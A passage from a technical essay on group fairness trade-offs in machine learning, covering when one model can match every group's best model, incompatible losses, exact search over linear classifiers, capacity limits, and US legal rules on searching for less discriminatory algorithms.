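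| | High income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Moves often | 80% | 40% |
| Moves rarely | 40% | 80% |

An error is a loan to someone who won't repay or a refusal to someone who would. Each group's oracle lends only to the people with an 80% chance of repaying, which gives an error rate of 30%. A joint model that doesn't know people's incomes has four simple rules to choose from:

| Rule | Errors, high income | Errors, low income |
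|---|---|---|
| Lend only to people who move often | 30% | 70% |
| Lend only to people who move rarely | 70% | 30% |
| Lend to everyone | 40% | 40% |
| Lend to nobody | 60% | 60% |

None of these is a match, but the model could also mix the rules at random. To cover every possible model, we can use the fact that the largest excess loss is never smaller than a weighted average of the excess losses:

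max over g of [L_g(f) − L_g(h_g)] ≥ Σ w_g·[L_g(f) − L_g(h_g)],

where the weights w_g are at least zero and add up to 1. With an averaged loss, we can find the lowest possible value of the right-hand side by choosing the best decision for each input separately. With equal weights, lending to people who move often gives an average error rate of 40%, and refusing them gives 60%. The figures are the same for people who rarely move. No model can therefore average less than 40% over the two groups, while the oracles average 30%, so at least one group has an excess loss of 10 percentage points or more. Lending to everyone reaches this limit exactly.

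Liang, Lu and Mu prove that one rule can give both groups their lowest possible error if the inputs reveal each person's group, or if the group adds no information about the outcome once the inputs are known. Sometimes there is no conflict even though the group does add information. For example, if 90% of people who move often repay in one group and 60% in the other, lending to them is the better decision in both groups.

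### When the model may not use the group

The lender could end the conflict by adding income to the inputs, but law or privacy rules sometimes forbid the use of group membership. California and Michigan, for example, bar the use of group identity in college admissions decisions. When such a rule applies, the frontier is real for every model that uses only the permitted inputs.

But those inputs may reveal the group anyway. Liang, Lu and Mu cite evidence that data on what people buy identify their gender almost perfectly and their income bracket fairly accurately. A joint model can use such data to predict each person's group and then apply that group's oracle. If it predicts the wrong group for 3% of each group's members, its error rate on each group is at most 3 percentage points above that of the group's oracle. A proof that relies on a missing group label must therefore also show that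 the other inputs don't reveal the group.

This can happen without anyone intending it. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) examined an algorithm without access to the protected attribute and found that its decisions still approximated a different threshold for each group. They ask whether such a model should count as discriminatory if explicit group thresholds do.

Developers can also create a frontier by removing inputs. Rothblum and Yona warn that a decision-maker who wanted to discriminate could delete the features that identify a group. Anyone who reports a genuine frontier of this kind should explain why the missing inputs are unavailable.

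### Which losses always allow a match?

The other way to rule out a match is through the loss. Rothblum and Yona call a loss *compatible* if a match exists for every population, every collection of groups, every benchmark class and every tolerance above zero. The joint model can be any function of the inputs, and the inputs determine who is in each group.

Averaged losses are compatible, and so are some others. A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on 80% of the days for which the forecast was 80%, and likewise for every other forecast. We can't judge calibration from a single forecast, so a loss that measures miscalibration isn't an average of separate losses for each day. It is still compatible because a predictor that outputs the true probabilities is calibrated within every group that the inputs define, and so always matches.

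Compatibility depends on whether the best prediction for each person can be determined from only that person's inputs and chance of a positive outcome. Rothblum and Yona call a loss *f-proper* if f is a fixed rule that uses only this information and applying it to everyone minimizes the loss on any population. For squared error, the rule is to predict the chance itself. For the share of wrong answers, it is to predict "positive" when the chance is at least one half.

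An f-proper loss is always compatible, because applying the rule to everyone is optimal for every group at once. The converse needs the assumption that a single input with a known chance of a positive outcome has only one best prediction. Suppose these individually best predictions fail to minimize the loss on some population, and the groups are each input value on its own plus the whole population. A model that matches on the single-input groups has to give the individually best predictions, so it falls short on the whole population. No model can match on all of these groups, so the loss isn't compatible.

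*Multicalibration*, which is calibration within many overlapping groups, has a similar limit when predicting something other than a probability. *The Scope of Multicalibration* (2023) proves that multicalibration is possible exactly when the predicted quantity is *elicitable*, meaning that some average loss is lowest when the prediction is correct. The median is elicitable, but the variance isn't. Suppose one kind of patient always stays in hospital for 2 days and another, equally common, always stays for 10. The variance is zero for each kind, so a perfect predictor gives zero for everyone. But across all the patients for whom it predicts zero, the variance is 16, so even the perfect predictor isn't calibrated.

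### A loss that rules out a match

Rothblum and Yona credit Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, with an example in which a common loss makes a match impossible. Groups A and B have 100 members each, and 20 people belong to both:

| People | Number | True outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Only in A | 80 | all positive |
| In both groups | 20 | 10 positive, 10 negative, unpredictable from the inputs |
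| Only in B | 80 | all negative |

The loss is the average of the false positive rate and the false negative rate. The first is the share of a group's negatives that the model gets wrong, and the second is the share of the group's positives that the model gets wrong.

Group A has 90 positives and 10 negatives. Its oracle predicts "positive" for people only in A and "negative" for people in both groups. It misses 10 of the 90 positives and has no false positives, so its loss is (0 + 1/9)/2, or about 0.056. Group B has 10 positives and 90 negatives. Its oracle predicts "negative" for people only in B and "positive" for people in both groups, and its loss is also about 0.056.

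Suppose a joint model classifies everyone outside the overlap correctly. Within the overlap, it can only choose a probability p of predicting "positive", since nothing in the inputs separates the positives from the negatives. Its losses are

L_A = (p + (1 − p)/9)/2 and L_B = ((1 − p) + p/9)/2.

They add up to 5/9 for every p, so at least one of them is 0.278 or more. The excess loss on that group is then at least 0.222, about four times the oracle's entire loss. Mistakes outside the overlap would only increase this excess.

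The model's inputs show that these 20 people belong to both groups, so the conflict doesn't come from missing information about group membership. It arises because the same mistake counts differently in the two groups. A has only 10 negatives, so each false positive adds 0.05 to its loss. B has 90, so each adds only 0.0056. Each false negative adds 0.0056 to A's loss and 0.05 to B's. The best prediction for a shared person therefore depends on who else is in the group, which can't happen with an f-proper loss.

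The conflict disappears when loss is the ordinary error rate, because every mistake about a shared person then adds 0.01 to both groups' losses. Both oracles have an error rate of 10%, and so does the joint model on average, whatever p is.

The proof needs all three features of the example: groups that overlap, outcomes in the overlap that nobody can predict, and a loss that depends on each group's own mix of outcomes. Developers often encounter this loss as *balanced accuracy*, which is 1 minus the average of the two rates and is popular when one outcome is rare. A developer who needs to give rare cases extra weight can avoid the problem by fixing that weight in advance, for instance by counting a missed case as five false alarms in every group. This is an averaged loss, so a match exists again. The original trade-off was therefore genuine for any model judged by balanced accuracy, although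 a developer free to change the loss could have fixed it as a misspecification.

Rothblum and Yona show that the impossibility can also arise with a loss that is easier to estimate than the false positive rate, which is hard to estimate in a group with very few negatives. The loss in their second example combines the error rate with a large penalty for treating similar people differently. The people in both S and T have positive outcomes, but the penalty counts them as similar to the other members of S, whose outcomes are all negative. The best model for S predicts "negative" for everyone to avoid the penalty. The other members of T have positive outcomes and don't count as similar to the people in both groups, so the best model for T predicts "positive" for everyone. Again, no model can make both predictions for the people in both groups.

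### Accuracy and equal selection rates

Researchers have derived other limits directly from the data, but many of these concern equality between groups instead of how well a model does on each. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, study how accurate a model can be while it selects the same share of each group, for example for a job or a loan. They measure a model's usefulness to the firm by

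U = (true positive rate) − λ·(false positive rate),

where λ sets the cost of selecting unqualified people. Let n₁ and n₂ be the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ the numbers of qualified and unqualified people overall, and BR₁ and BR₂ the shares of each group that are qualified, with BR₁ the larger. Equal selection rates are possible only if U is at most

U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λ·n₂/n₋)·(BR₁ − BR₂).

The formula comes from starting with a perfect classifier and adding errors until the selection rates are equal. Suppose group 1 has 600 applicants, half of them qualified, and group 2 has 400, a quarter of them qualified. A perfect classifier selects 50% of group 1 and 25% of group 2. The firm can equalize the rates by rejecting 150 qualified people in group 1 or by accepting 100 unqualified people in group 2. With λ = 1, the second option gives the higher value, U* = 1 − 100/600, or about 0.83.

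A model that makes 100 errors among 1,000 applicants is 90% accurate. No model more accurate than that can have equal selection rates. At 95% accuracy, the smallest possible gap is 12.5 percentage points. At 90% or below, the data alone don't force any gap. Laufer and colleagues compared such limits with real models on two standard datasets, one on income and one on credit, and concluded that the limits matter only at extremely high accuracy. A firm whose model is 80% accurate can't use this limit to defend unequal selection rates.

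The limit is much more useful for ruling models out than for showing what a firm could achieve. In the example, the firm can reach 90% accuracy with equal rates only if it knows exactly which applicants are qualified. A model that has to predict this from the inputs may be unable to. Even with full information, finding the least discriminatory model can be computationally hard.

More importantly, the limit doesn't show a trade-off between the groups. The perfect classifier makes no errors on either group, so it matches both oracles, but its selection rates differ by 25 percentage points. A firm that has to choose between accuracy and equal selection rates may not have to trade one group's accuracy for the other's.

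The same is true of equal error rates. In an example from Liang, Lu and Mu, a test score of 0 or 1 predicts a yes-or-no outcome correctly for 75% of one group and 67% of another. Following the score is the best rule for both groups, so it matches both oracles, with error rates of 25% and 33%. If group membership isn't an input to the model, the only way to equalize these rates is to ignore the score, which gives both groups an error rate of 50%. If it is an input, the model can also be designed to make more errors on the first group until the rates are equal. Blum and Lykouris argue that this would be clearly inappropriate in medicine, for instance, where each group needs good predictions and gains nothing when another group gets worse ones.

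### Bounds over every decision rule

The limit from group sizes and selection rates is loose because it allows for models that predict every outcome correctly. Tighter bounds account for how well the inputs predict outcomes. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) calculate the highest accuracy any classifier could reach under a given fairness requirement, such as nearly equal error rates, if its developers had unlimited data and computing power. They attribute the shortfall that would remain even then to the data, and any further shortfall to choices made during development.

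The algorithm can't check every classifier, so it works with the table of error rates that a classifier produces for each group. A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell implies that a classifier's decisions can't carry more information about people's groups and outcomes than the inputs do, which rules out many tables. The algorithm starts with too large a set of tables and gradually removes impossible ones, so the calculated limit comes down towards the true one.

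On standard datasets about income and criminal reoffending, existing fairness methods came close to the limit. This also supports the calculation of the limit, because no real model could come close if the limit were much too generous. When data were missing in different patterns for different groups, the limit became much worse. A shortfall that comes from the data can therefore still be fixed in some cases, for example by collecting the missing measurements.

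Wilms and Heitz derive a bound over all rules for yes-or-no decisions, including rules that use the group. They prove that every rule on the frontier applies a threshold for each group to people's probability of a positive outcome. Suppose a lender accepts someone with a 40% chance of repaying and rejects someone from the same group with a 70% chance. Swapping the two decisions leaves the group's selection rate unchanged and raises the lender's expected profit, so the original rule wasn't on the frontier. Trying every combination of thresholds is therefore enough to find the frontier. With two groups and 1,000 possible thresholds for each, there are about 4 million combinations, because a rule may accept people either above or below the threshold in each group.

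Accepting people below a threshold can be optimal for some measures of fairness, though it seems perverse. In one simulation, a decision in someone's favor helps them if their outcome is positive and harms them if it is negative, as a treatment with severe side effects might. The fairness score is the gap between the groups' average benefits. On most of the frontier, the best rule for one group favors the people with the lowest probabilities of a positive outcome. Researchers who considered only rules that accept people above a threshold would have reported a frontier that other rules can beat.

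Here too, the frontier shows a trade-off between the decision-maker's goal and equality. In the same simulation, the decision-maker gains 1 from a correct positive decision and loses 0.5 from an incorrect one, so the most profitable rule accepts everyone with a probability above one third. This threshold is the same for both groups and yields the most profit on each, so the rule matches both oracles when profit is the measure. The trade-off arises only when the decision-maker also wants to narrow the gap in benefits.

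### How errors in the estimates weaken the proof

A bound over all decision rules is a proof only if the probabilities behind it are correct. We can't observe these probabilities directly, only whether each borrower repays. Wilms and Heitz suggest two ways to estimate the frontier.

The first approach is to train a model that predicts each person's probability and then try different thresholds on new data. They did this for income data, with a logistic regression trained on 5,000 people and tested on 40,222. The resulting curve was clearly better than that of an earlier algorithm. But every point on it is the measured result of a decision rule, so the curve only shows what is possible, and a better predictor than logistic regression could go beyond it. To show that no rule can, they would need a predictor close to the Bayes optimal one.

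The second way is to estimate only how the probabilities are distributed within each group, and to calculate the limit from that. This is easier than predicting each person's probability, but the calculated limit can be too high or too low. Suppose half of a group has a 90% chance of repaying and the other half has a 10% chance, so the highest possible accuracy is 90%. An overconfident estimate of 99% and 1% gives a limit of 99%, which is true but weaker than it could be. A crude estimate of 50% for everyone gives a limit of 50%, which is false because a better model would exceed it. The crude estimate is perfectly calibrated, so a calibration check wouldn't reveal the problem. If the estimated probabilities are off by an average of δ, the calculated accuracy limit can be off by as much as δ. A proof that rules out a match within 1 percentage point may therefore need probabilities that are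 accurate to within 1 point on average.

Crude estimates can also make groups seem to compete when they don't. In the address example, suppose the lender's records include the reason for each move, and that moving for a new job is a good sign in both groups while an eviction is a bad one. If the model that estimates the probabilities ignores the reason, it treats people with different records as identical, and the calculation shows a conflict that a better joint model could avoid.

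When the inputs take only a few values, the lender can count outcomes instead of relying on a model. The bound of 10 percentage points in the address example depends on the two repayment rates of 40%. If either group's rate were 50%, lending and refusing would be equally good for those people, so the joint model could follow the other group's oracle without doing worse for them. If the lender has records of 100 borrowers for each rate, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 30% to 50%. At the upper end, the bound falls to less than half a percentage point. With 10,000 borrowers for each rate, the upper end is about 41%, and the lender can still rule out any match within 9 percentage points.

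With dozens of inputs, most combinations occur only once, so the lender can't estimate the probabilities by counting and needs a model instead. The proof then depends on how good that model is. If it misses a pattern that a better model would find, the calculated frontier may be no more genuine than one from a failed search.

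## What can be proved about one class or size of model?

Most developers have already chosen an architecture and a size, so they only need to know whether some model in that class matches. They can rule out a match with a lower bound, a proof that every model in the class has at least a certain loss. Such a proof can succeed even when a model outside the class matches.

### Adding up the losses

Suppose each oracle has the lowest loss that any permitted model can reach on its group, so no joint model can beat an oracle. A joint model that matches every oracle exactly then has the same total loss as the oracles. The reverse also holds. If the totals are equal, the joint model can't be worse on any group, because it would have to beat another group's oracle to make up for it. A match therefore exists exactly when

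min over f of Σ L_g(f) = Σ L_g(h_g).

If a lower bound on the left side is above the right side, the frontier is genuine for that class.

For example, suppose a model consists of a single number t, and the losses of two groups are t² and (t − 2)². The oracles are t = 0 and t = 2, and their losses add up to 0. A joint model has to use one t for both groups, so its total loss is

t² + (t − 2)² = 2(t − 1)² + 2.

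The squared term can't be negative, so the total is at least 2 and no match exists. At least one group must have a loss of 1 or more, and at t = 1 each group has a loss of exactly 1.

With a tolerance of ε and K groups, a match can have a total excess loss of up to K·ε, so to rule out a match, the lower bound on total loss has to exceed the oracles' total by more than K·ε. This can make the result much weaker than necessary. In the four-group example, the best model with only a sex term and an age term misclassifies one whole group, so its total excess loss is 1. Adding up the losses rules out a match only for tolerances below 0.25. The earlier algebra rules it out for every tolerance below 1, because it shows that some group is always entirely misclassified.

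Weak oracles can't produce a false proof of this kind. They make the oracles' total too high, so the lower bound has to be higher to exceed it. If the bound still exceeds it, no joint model matches these oracles or would match better ones. Weak oracles are a problem only when the totals are equal, because a joint model could then beat a weak oracle on one group and fall short on another.

### Why convex problems give proofs

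A loss is *convex* in a model's parameters if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. A smooth convex graph also never falls below any of its tangents, so the loss and slope at one setting give a lower bound on the loss at every other setting.

In the example with t, suppose training stops early at t = 1.1. The total loss is 2.02 and the slope is 0.4, so the tangent falls to 1.58 at t = 0. Moving t below 0 or above 2 raises both groups' losses. The total is therefore at least 1.58 for every t, which proves there is no match even though training hadn't found the best joint model.

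Giving the groups different weights can improve the bound. If the second group's loss is 4(t − 2)² instead, equal weights show that some group's loss is at least 1.6. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 raise this bound to 16/9, or about 1.78. No higher bound is possible, because t = 4/3 gives both groups a loss of 16/9.

Linear regression with squared error and logistic regression with its usual loss are both convex, so an ordinary training run can prove a frontier on the training data. But the proof applies only to the loss that the developers minimized. In the simulation by Cousins and colleagues, for example, no single logistic regression could minimize the usual loss for all three groups. The groups' true coefficients differ only in size, however, so if the models have no constant term, the best model for each group predicts "positive" for the same inputs. All three models therefore make the same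 number of errors.

The loss of a deep network isn't convex in its parameters. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the outputs. If the loss were convex, averaging the original and swapped parameters would give a network at least as good. But averaging makes the two units identical, which usually makes the network worse.

The effect can be large, as it was when Wang and colleagues averaged the four specialists. If the failure rate were convex, the averaged model could not have failed at the telecom task more often than the specialists did on average, but it failed almost every time. When training a deep network stops improving, developers therefore know at most that small changes to the parameters don't help. There may be a much better joint model with quite different parameters.

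### Searching every linear classifier

The number of wrong answers isn't convex even for a linear classifier. A small change to the coefficients has no effect until somebody crosses the boundary, and then the number jumps. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, deal with this by searching the whole class. They look for the linear classifier with the smallest gap between two groups' false negative rates (among people who would repay, the share who don't get a loan), considering only classifiers whose overall false negative and false positive rates are no higher than those of the lender's current model.

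They write the search as a *mixed-integer program*. The coefficients can take any value between −1 and 1, but each applicant also has a variable that must be 0 or 1, where 1 means that the classifier is wrong about that applicant. A solver then uses a method called branch and bound:

1. Let the 0-or-1 variables take fractions as well. The problem becomes convex, and its solution is a lower bound on the gap.
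2. Choose an applicant and split the problem into two cases, one where the classifier is right about that person and one where it is wrong.
3. Calculate a lower bound for each case, and discard any case that can't beat the best classifier found so far.
4. Keep splitting the remaining cases until none are left.

For 1,000 applicants there are 2 to the power of 1,000 combinations of right and wrong answers, so the method is practical only if it can discard huge numbers of them at once. If the solver runs out of time, it still reports its best classifier and a lower bound for the whole class. If it finds that no combination can meet the limits on the error rates, it has proved that no linear classifier meets them.

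Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits on three datasets, with between 200 and about 6,500 people per audit and 30 to 147 inputs. Each audit had a one-hour limit on an ordinary processor. In 14 of them, the solver proved that its classifier was the best possible, often within minutes. In one of the other four, the solver narrowed the gap from 13.9 percentage points to 3.3 within the hour, which provided a witness for a large improvement but left open whether a larger one existed.

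These audits concern equality between groups, but developers could use the same method to test whether one model can match every group's oracle. They would cap each group's errors at its oracle's errors plus the tolerance. If the solver showed that no linear classifier meets all the limits, that would prove a genuine frontier for linear classifiers on that data.

The limits in the program have to match those in the claim exactly. Gillis and colleagues conclude that the German credit dataset has no linear alternative to a random forest that is fairer and equally accurate. But their audits of random forests allowed slightly higher error rates than the forest's, and the solver returned classifiers with more false positives. This doesn't rule out a fairer linear classifier without the extra false positives, which would take another run with stricter limits.

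A result proved for a sample may also fail to hold for new people. In one audit of the same dataset, the best classifier had a false positive rate of 28.8% among the 200 people used in the search, compared with 30.5% for the current model. On new data, its rate was 62.3%, compared with 34.4% for the current model. With 56 inputs and only 200 people, the search had found coefficients that fit those people.

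Developers who want to prove a frontier can set up the test so that this overfitting makes a frontier harder to show. The lowest total loss joint models can reach on a sample is, on average, no higher than the lowest they can reach on the whole population, so a lower bound from the sample is conservative. Developers should measure the oracles' losses on new data, where they are on average no lower than the best possible. If the joint models' lower bound still exceeds the oracles' total by more than sampling error can explain, the frontier probably holds for the population too.

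### A richer class can remove the frontier

Exact search can also cover sets of near-optimal models, which researchers call *Rashomon sets*. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, calculated how far such models can favor either of two groups. They studied two classes:

- *Scoring systems* are linear classifiers whose coefficients come from a short list of whole numbers, so people can add up the score by hand.
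- *Decision diagrams* resemble decision trees, but their branches can rejoin. Each split in these diagrams is itself a linear classifier, so the class includes every scoring system.

In one dataset the task was to predict which credit card customers would miss a payment. With 21 attributes, a threshold and 15 permitted values for each coefficient, there are more than 10^25 scoring systems. The solver still found the exact limits for samples of 500 people. Each run had an hour of processor time, and all runs finished after at most five restarts.

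The table shows the smallest and largest differences between men's and women's rates of predicted default, in percentage points. A negative number means the model predicts default more often for women. The first column shows how far a model's loss may exceed the lowest loss in its class, as a share of the gap between that lowest loss and the loss from always predicting the more common outcome.

| Permitted extra loss | Scoring systems with at most 9 coefficients | Decision diagrams with at most 4 splits |
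|---|---|---|
| 5% | −9.8 to −1.7 | −27.3 to 19.7 |
| 10% | −12.4 to −0.9 | −29.2 to 20.2 |
| 20% | −17.6 to 5.3 | −31.2 to 21.5 |

In the first two rows, even the scoring system most favorable to women predicts default more often for them than for men. Langlade and colleagues describe this disparity as certifiably inevitable for scoring systems this simple and accurate. Among near-optimal decision diagrams, however, some favor women and others favor men. The proof about scoring systems is therefore not evidence that every kind of model fitted to these data must have this disparity.

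Even for scoring systems, the disparity wasn't inevitable in every sample. The figures are averages over five random samples, and the upper limit of −0.9 has a standard deviation of 10.8 points. If all five upper limits were zero or below and averaged −0.9, their standard deviation couldn't exceed about 2 points. So the upper limit was above zero in at least one sample, which means some scoring system that was simple and accurate enough predicted default more often for men.

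### How hard can exact search be?

Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a less discriminatory alternative exists is NP-complete, even if the firm knows everyone's chance of a positive outcome and may use any decision rule. Their proof starts from the classic hard problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to zero. For example, 5, 8, −3 and −10 add up to zero, but if we replace −10 with −11, no selection from the list does. Four numbers have only 15 possible selections, but 100 numbers have about 10^30.

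Each number becomes a type of applicant. A positive number becomes a proportional number of people in group 1, and a negative number becomes people in group 2. Applicants of the same type have identical inputs, so the firm has to accept or reject them together. Extra applicants make the groups equally large, so the selection rates are equal only if the numbers for the accepted types add up to zero. The starting model accepts one person from group 1, which makes the gap in selection rates so small that any smaller gap must be zero. A method that always finds an alternative when one exists would therefore also find numbers that add up to zero whenever the list contains them.

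Anyone can quickly check a proposed alternative by adding up its selection rates and its usefulness to the firm. When no alternative exists, there may be no comparably short proof of that, and most complexity theorists expect that some cases have none. So even when the firm has complete information, failing to find an alternative is less conclusive than finding one.

In response to their own result, Laufer and colleagues say that a firm rarely needs the very best model. If an alternative counts only when it narrows the gap by more than a small margin ε, they say a firm can find one in time proportional to n³/ε. The search then takes ten times as long if the margin is a tenth of the size.

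The hard cases also require enormous numbers, which real datasets don't contain. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, half in each group. A computer can go through the types of applicant one by one and record the greatest usefulness found so far for every pair of counts of people accepted from the two groups. There are 501 × 501 pairs of counts and at most 1,000 types, so about 250 million updates give the exact answer.

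*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) similarly shows that, under certain conditions, the fairest near-optimal model can be found very efficiently. The paper allows all 2^N ways of labeling N people, including many that no logistic regression could produce. Its result can therefore set an upper limit on what a restricted class could achieve, but it may not provide a usable model.

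These shortcuts work only if the firm can decide about each type of applicant separately. In a restricted class, the same coefficients determine every decision, so accepting one type may force the firm to accept another. Laufer and colleagues stress that their reply doesn't show that ordinary training within a restricted class can find a near-optimal alternative, although they cite other researchers' methods for several classes. For linear classifiers, even minimizing the total number of errors is NP-hard. But NP-hardness describes the worst case, and the solver Gillis and colleagues used finished most of its audits within an hour.

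### How much can a shared representation carry?

For a large network, it may be easier to prove something about its size than to search every setting of its parameters. Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, considers a network that performs several tasks on the same input. For example, it might predict whether a photo shows an animal and whether someone took it indoors. The network first calculates a shared representation Z, and each task's prediction depends only on Z. Khan proves that

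Σ I(Z; Y_t) ≤ C + TC(Y).

The left side adds up the bits of information Z contains about each task's label Y_t. C is the most information Z can carry about the input, and TC(Y), the *total correlation*, measures how much the labels overlap. For instance, if two labels are always the same, one bit in Z can serve both tasks.

Suppose the two photo labels are independent and each is "yes" half the time, so together they contain 2 bits, but Z can carry only 1.5 bits. Z then leaves at least 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the pair of labels. The usual loss for predicted probabilities, measured in bits, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so the losses on the two tasks add up to at least 0.5 bits.

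A specialist needs only 1 bit, which fits into Z, so both oracles can have zero loss. The joint model's total loss is at least 0.5 bits, which proves a genuine frontier. At least one task must therefore have an excess loss of 0.25 bits or more. A network can reach this limit exactly by hiding each label at random a quarter of the time, so that Z carries 0.75 bits about each.

If the labels agree 90% of the time, together they contain only about 1.47 bits, so both fit into the same representation and the frontier disappears. With independent labels, C has to grow in proportion to the number of tasks. If Z can carry 8 bits and there are 20 independent yes-or-no labels, the average loss is at least 0.6 bits per task.

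This limit is hard to apply to a real network because C may be very large. Four activations with 16 bits each can carry up to 64 bits, which is more than enough for a dozen yes-or-no labels. Khan therefore adds random noise to the activations to calculate a smaller C for *low-rank adapters*, which are small trainable additions to a frozen network. The real adapters don't have this noise, so the calculation gives an approximate limit, not a proof.

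Khan's own results suggest that a lack of capacity wasn't the only problem. When a single adapter had to detect twelve emotions in the same texts, increasing its rank (roughly its width) from 4 to 24 reduced its average score from 0.744 to 0.596, where 0.5 is chance. The wider adapter can represent everything the narrower one can, so at least this part of the shortfall was due to training rather than capacity.

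### What do separate groups compete for?

Khan's limit applies when one representation has to serve several tasks at the same time. Separate groups usually don't require this. If each patient belongs to either hospital S or hospital T, the network has to predict only one label per patient. It can use all 1.5 bits for a patient from S, then all 1.5 bits again for the next patient, from T. Each label needs only one bit, so the network can match both oracles even though the two patients' labels together contain 2 bits.

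But the parameters are the same for every patient. If the two groups need different facts or rules, the network has to store all of them in those parameters.

A counting argument can show when a joint model is too small to match a specialist on every group. A network with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(P·b) settings, so it can represent at most that many different sets of answers. With 1,000 parameters of 16 bits, the limit is 2^16,000. Suppose each of two groups has 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers an experimenter set by tossing a coin. A specialist of this size has to store 10,000 bits, which may be possible. A joint model of the same size has to store 20,000 bits. There are 2^20,000 possible sets of answers, so the chance that any setting gets them all right is at most 1 in 2^4,000.

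The argument also works if the joint model may make some mistakes. Each setting is then accurate enough for more than one set of facts, but there are still far too few settings. At an allowed error rate of 3%, they cover less than one in 2^100 of all possible sets, so it is almost certain that every joint model in this class has an error rate above 3% on at least one group. If the developers can train two specialists that each know all 10,000 of their group's facts, they have shown that the frontier is genuine.

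The counting argument is hard to apply to real data because nobody knows how many bits the groups need. The coin tosses guarantee that the facts have no pattern, but real facts often have one. For example, a list recording whether each number from one to a million is even takes a million bits, but a rule that generates the list takes very few. Two groups may also need mostly the same information. Developers would have to prove that no short rule generates the data, and there is no general method for doing this. The groups together must also need more bits than the model has, and an 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit parameters has 128 billion.

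Networks may store far fewer bits than their parameters contain. Researchers can estimate how many by training a network on random facts and measuring how many it retains. Suppose the best result for some architecture is 4 bits per parameter. This proves that 4 bits per parameter are possible, but researchers have tried only some training methods, and a better one might store 6. If 4 were the limit, a network with 1,000 parameters would have room for only 4,000 bits, and two groups with 3,000 random facts each would compete for it. But the only proven limit is still 16 bits per parameter, which leaves plenty of room for both groups.

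## What does a long unsuccessful search show?

For most large models nobody has a proof that a match is impossible, so the evidence for a trade-off is usually a search that failed. US courts have to judge similar searches when someone claims that a firm's model discriminates. A *less discriminatory algorithm* is a model that serves the firm's purpose about as well as the current one, but with a smaller gap between the shares of each group that it selects for a job, loan or home. A plaintiff can prove that one exists by producing it. A firm that believes there is none can only describe how hard it looked. (The gap measures equality between groups, not how well a model does on each, but both kinds of search raise the question of when to stop.)

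### Who has to prove what?

In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled that employers may not use practices that disproportionately exclude a disadvantaged group, unless they can show a business necessity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) describes how courts and agencies have since disagreed about who must prove whether an acceptable alternative exists. Some lower courts made the employer show that there was none. In 1975 the Supreme Court instead described the rule that now applies, under which the plaintiff has to show that there is one, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. The federal housing department chose the same rule for housing cases in 2013, because it "does not require either party to prove a negative".

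Producing an alternative can be very hard because training is expensive and the plaintiff may not have access to the firm's data or model. Cen and colleagues describe a plaintiff who asks for the data and then the model. The firm replies that both are trade secrets, and the judge agrees.

In another sense, producing an alternative is too easy. Laufer and colleagues point out that if no two applicants are identical, a plaintiff can write a rule that accepts only the people in the firm's old data who repaid their loans, and everyone in the newer data that the court uses to measure the gap. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and shows no gap on the new data, but it is useless for the next applicant. By the time of a trial, no data are left that would be new to both sides. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to judge whether the plaintiff's model can be expected to work on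 new people, for instance by asking whether it is much more complex than the firm's.

### Should firms have a duty to search?

Black and colleagues want to move part of the burden to the firm. To justify a model that selects one group less often, the firm would have to show that it had made a reasonable search for alternatives and document why it stopped. It would not have to prove that no alternative exists, and the plaintiff could still win by producing one that the search had missed. Black and colleagues argue that this requirement would add little work, because developers already train and compare many candidate models for accuracy and could compare the gaps between groups at the same time.

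The main example is Upstart, a lender that agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants less often than white applicants. It then tried every subset of the model's inputs, along with different training settings, and found several models with smaller gaps and similar performance. Upstart refused to adopt the monitor's approach, saying the alternatives would be unacceptably less accurate. The monitor had counted a model as equivalent if its performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original model's. Upstart didn't accept this tolerance, so finding actual alternative models didn't settle the dispute.

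Critics of a duty to search object that the search has no natural end, since another attempt might always find a better model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2022 financial services blog in which R. Pace complained that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". Without a duty to search, the plaintiff still bears the burden of finding an alternative.

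Federal agencies have recently moved away from such cases. Black and colleagues had suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could require searches, but in August 2026 the commission stopped enforcing claims of unintended discrimination, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also removed or narrowed three protections in its rules on equal access to credit. Two organizations sued over these changes in October, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes theirs as the second such lawsuit. The agencies' decisions don't repeal the 1991 statute, so workers can still bring these claims against employers themselves.

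### When is another model not worth training?

Hays and colleagues propose a stopping rule for a firm that repeatedly trains models with one fixed procedure. The models differ because the procedure involves chance, for example in how it splits or orders the data. The firm keeps the model with the smallest gap among those accurate enough for its purposes.

The expected gain from training one more model is the probability that it beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The rule sets an upper limit on each factor:

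1. If the firm has trained t models, and ties are impossible, the next one is the best of t + 1 with an average probability of 1/(t + 1). But the firm may have been unlucky so far, so the rule uses a higher figure, which for t of 2 or more is

   p̄ = 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, this limit is high enough at every stage of the search, so the firm can check its results as it goes and decide when to stop.

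2. The gap can't fall below zero, so the improvement can't be larger than the smallest gap so far, u.

The expected gain is then at most u·p̄. The firm stops when this limit falls below the cost of training a model divided by the value of narrowing the gap by one unit. If a model costs $100 to train and the firm values each percentage point of narrowing at $10,000, it stops when the limit is below 0.01 percentage points.

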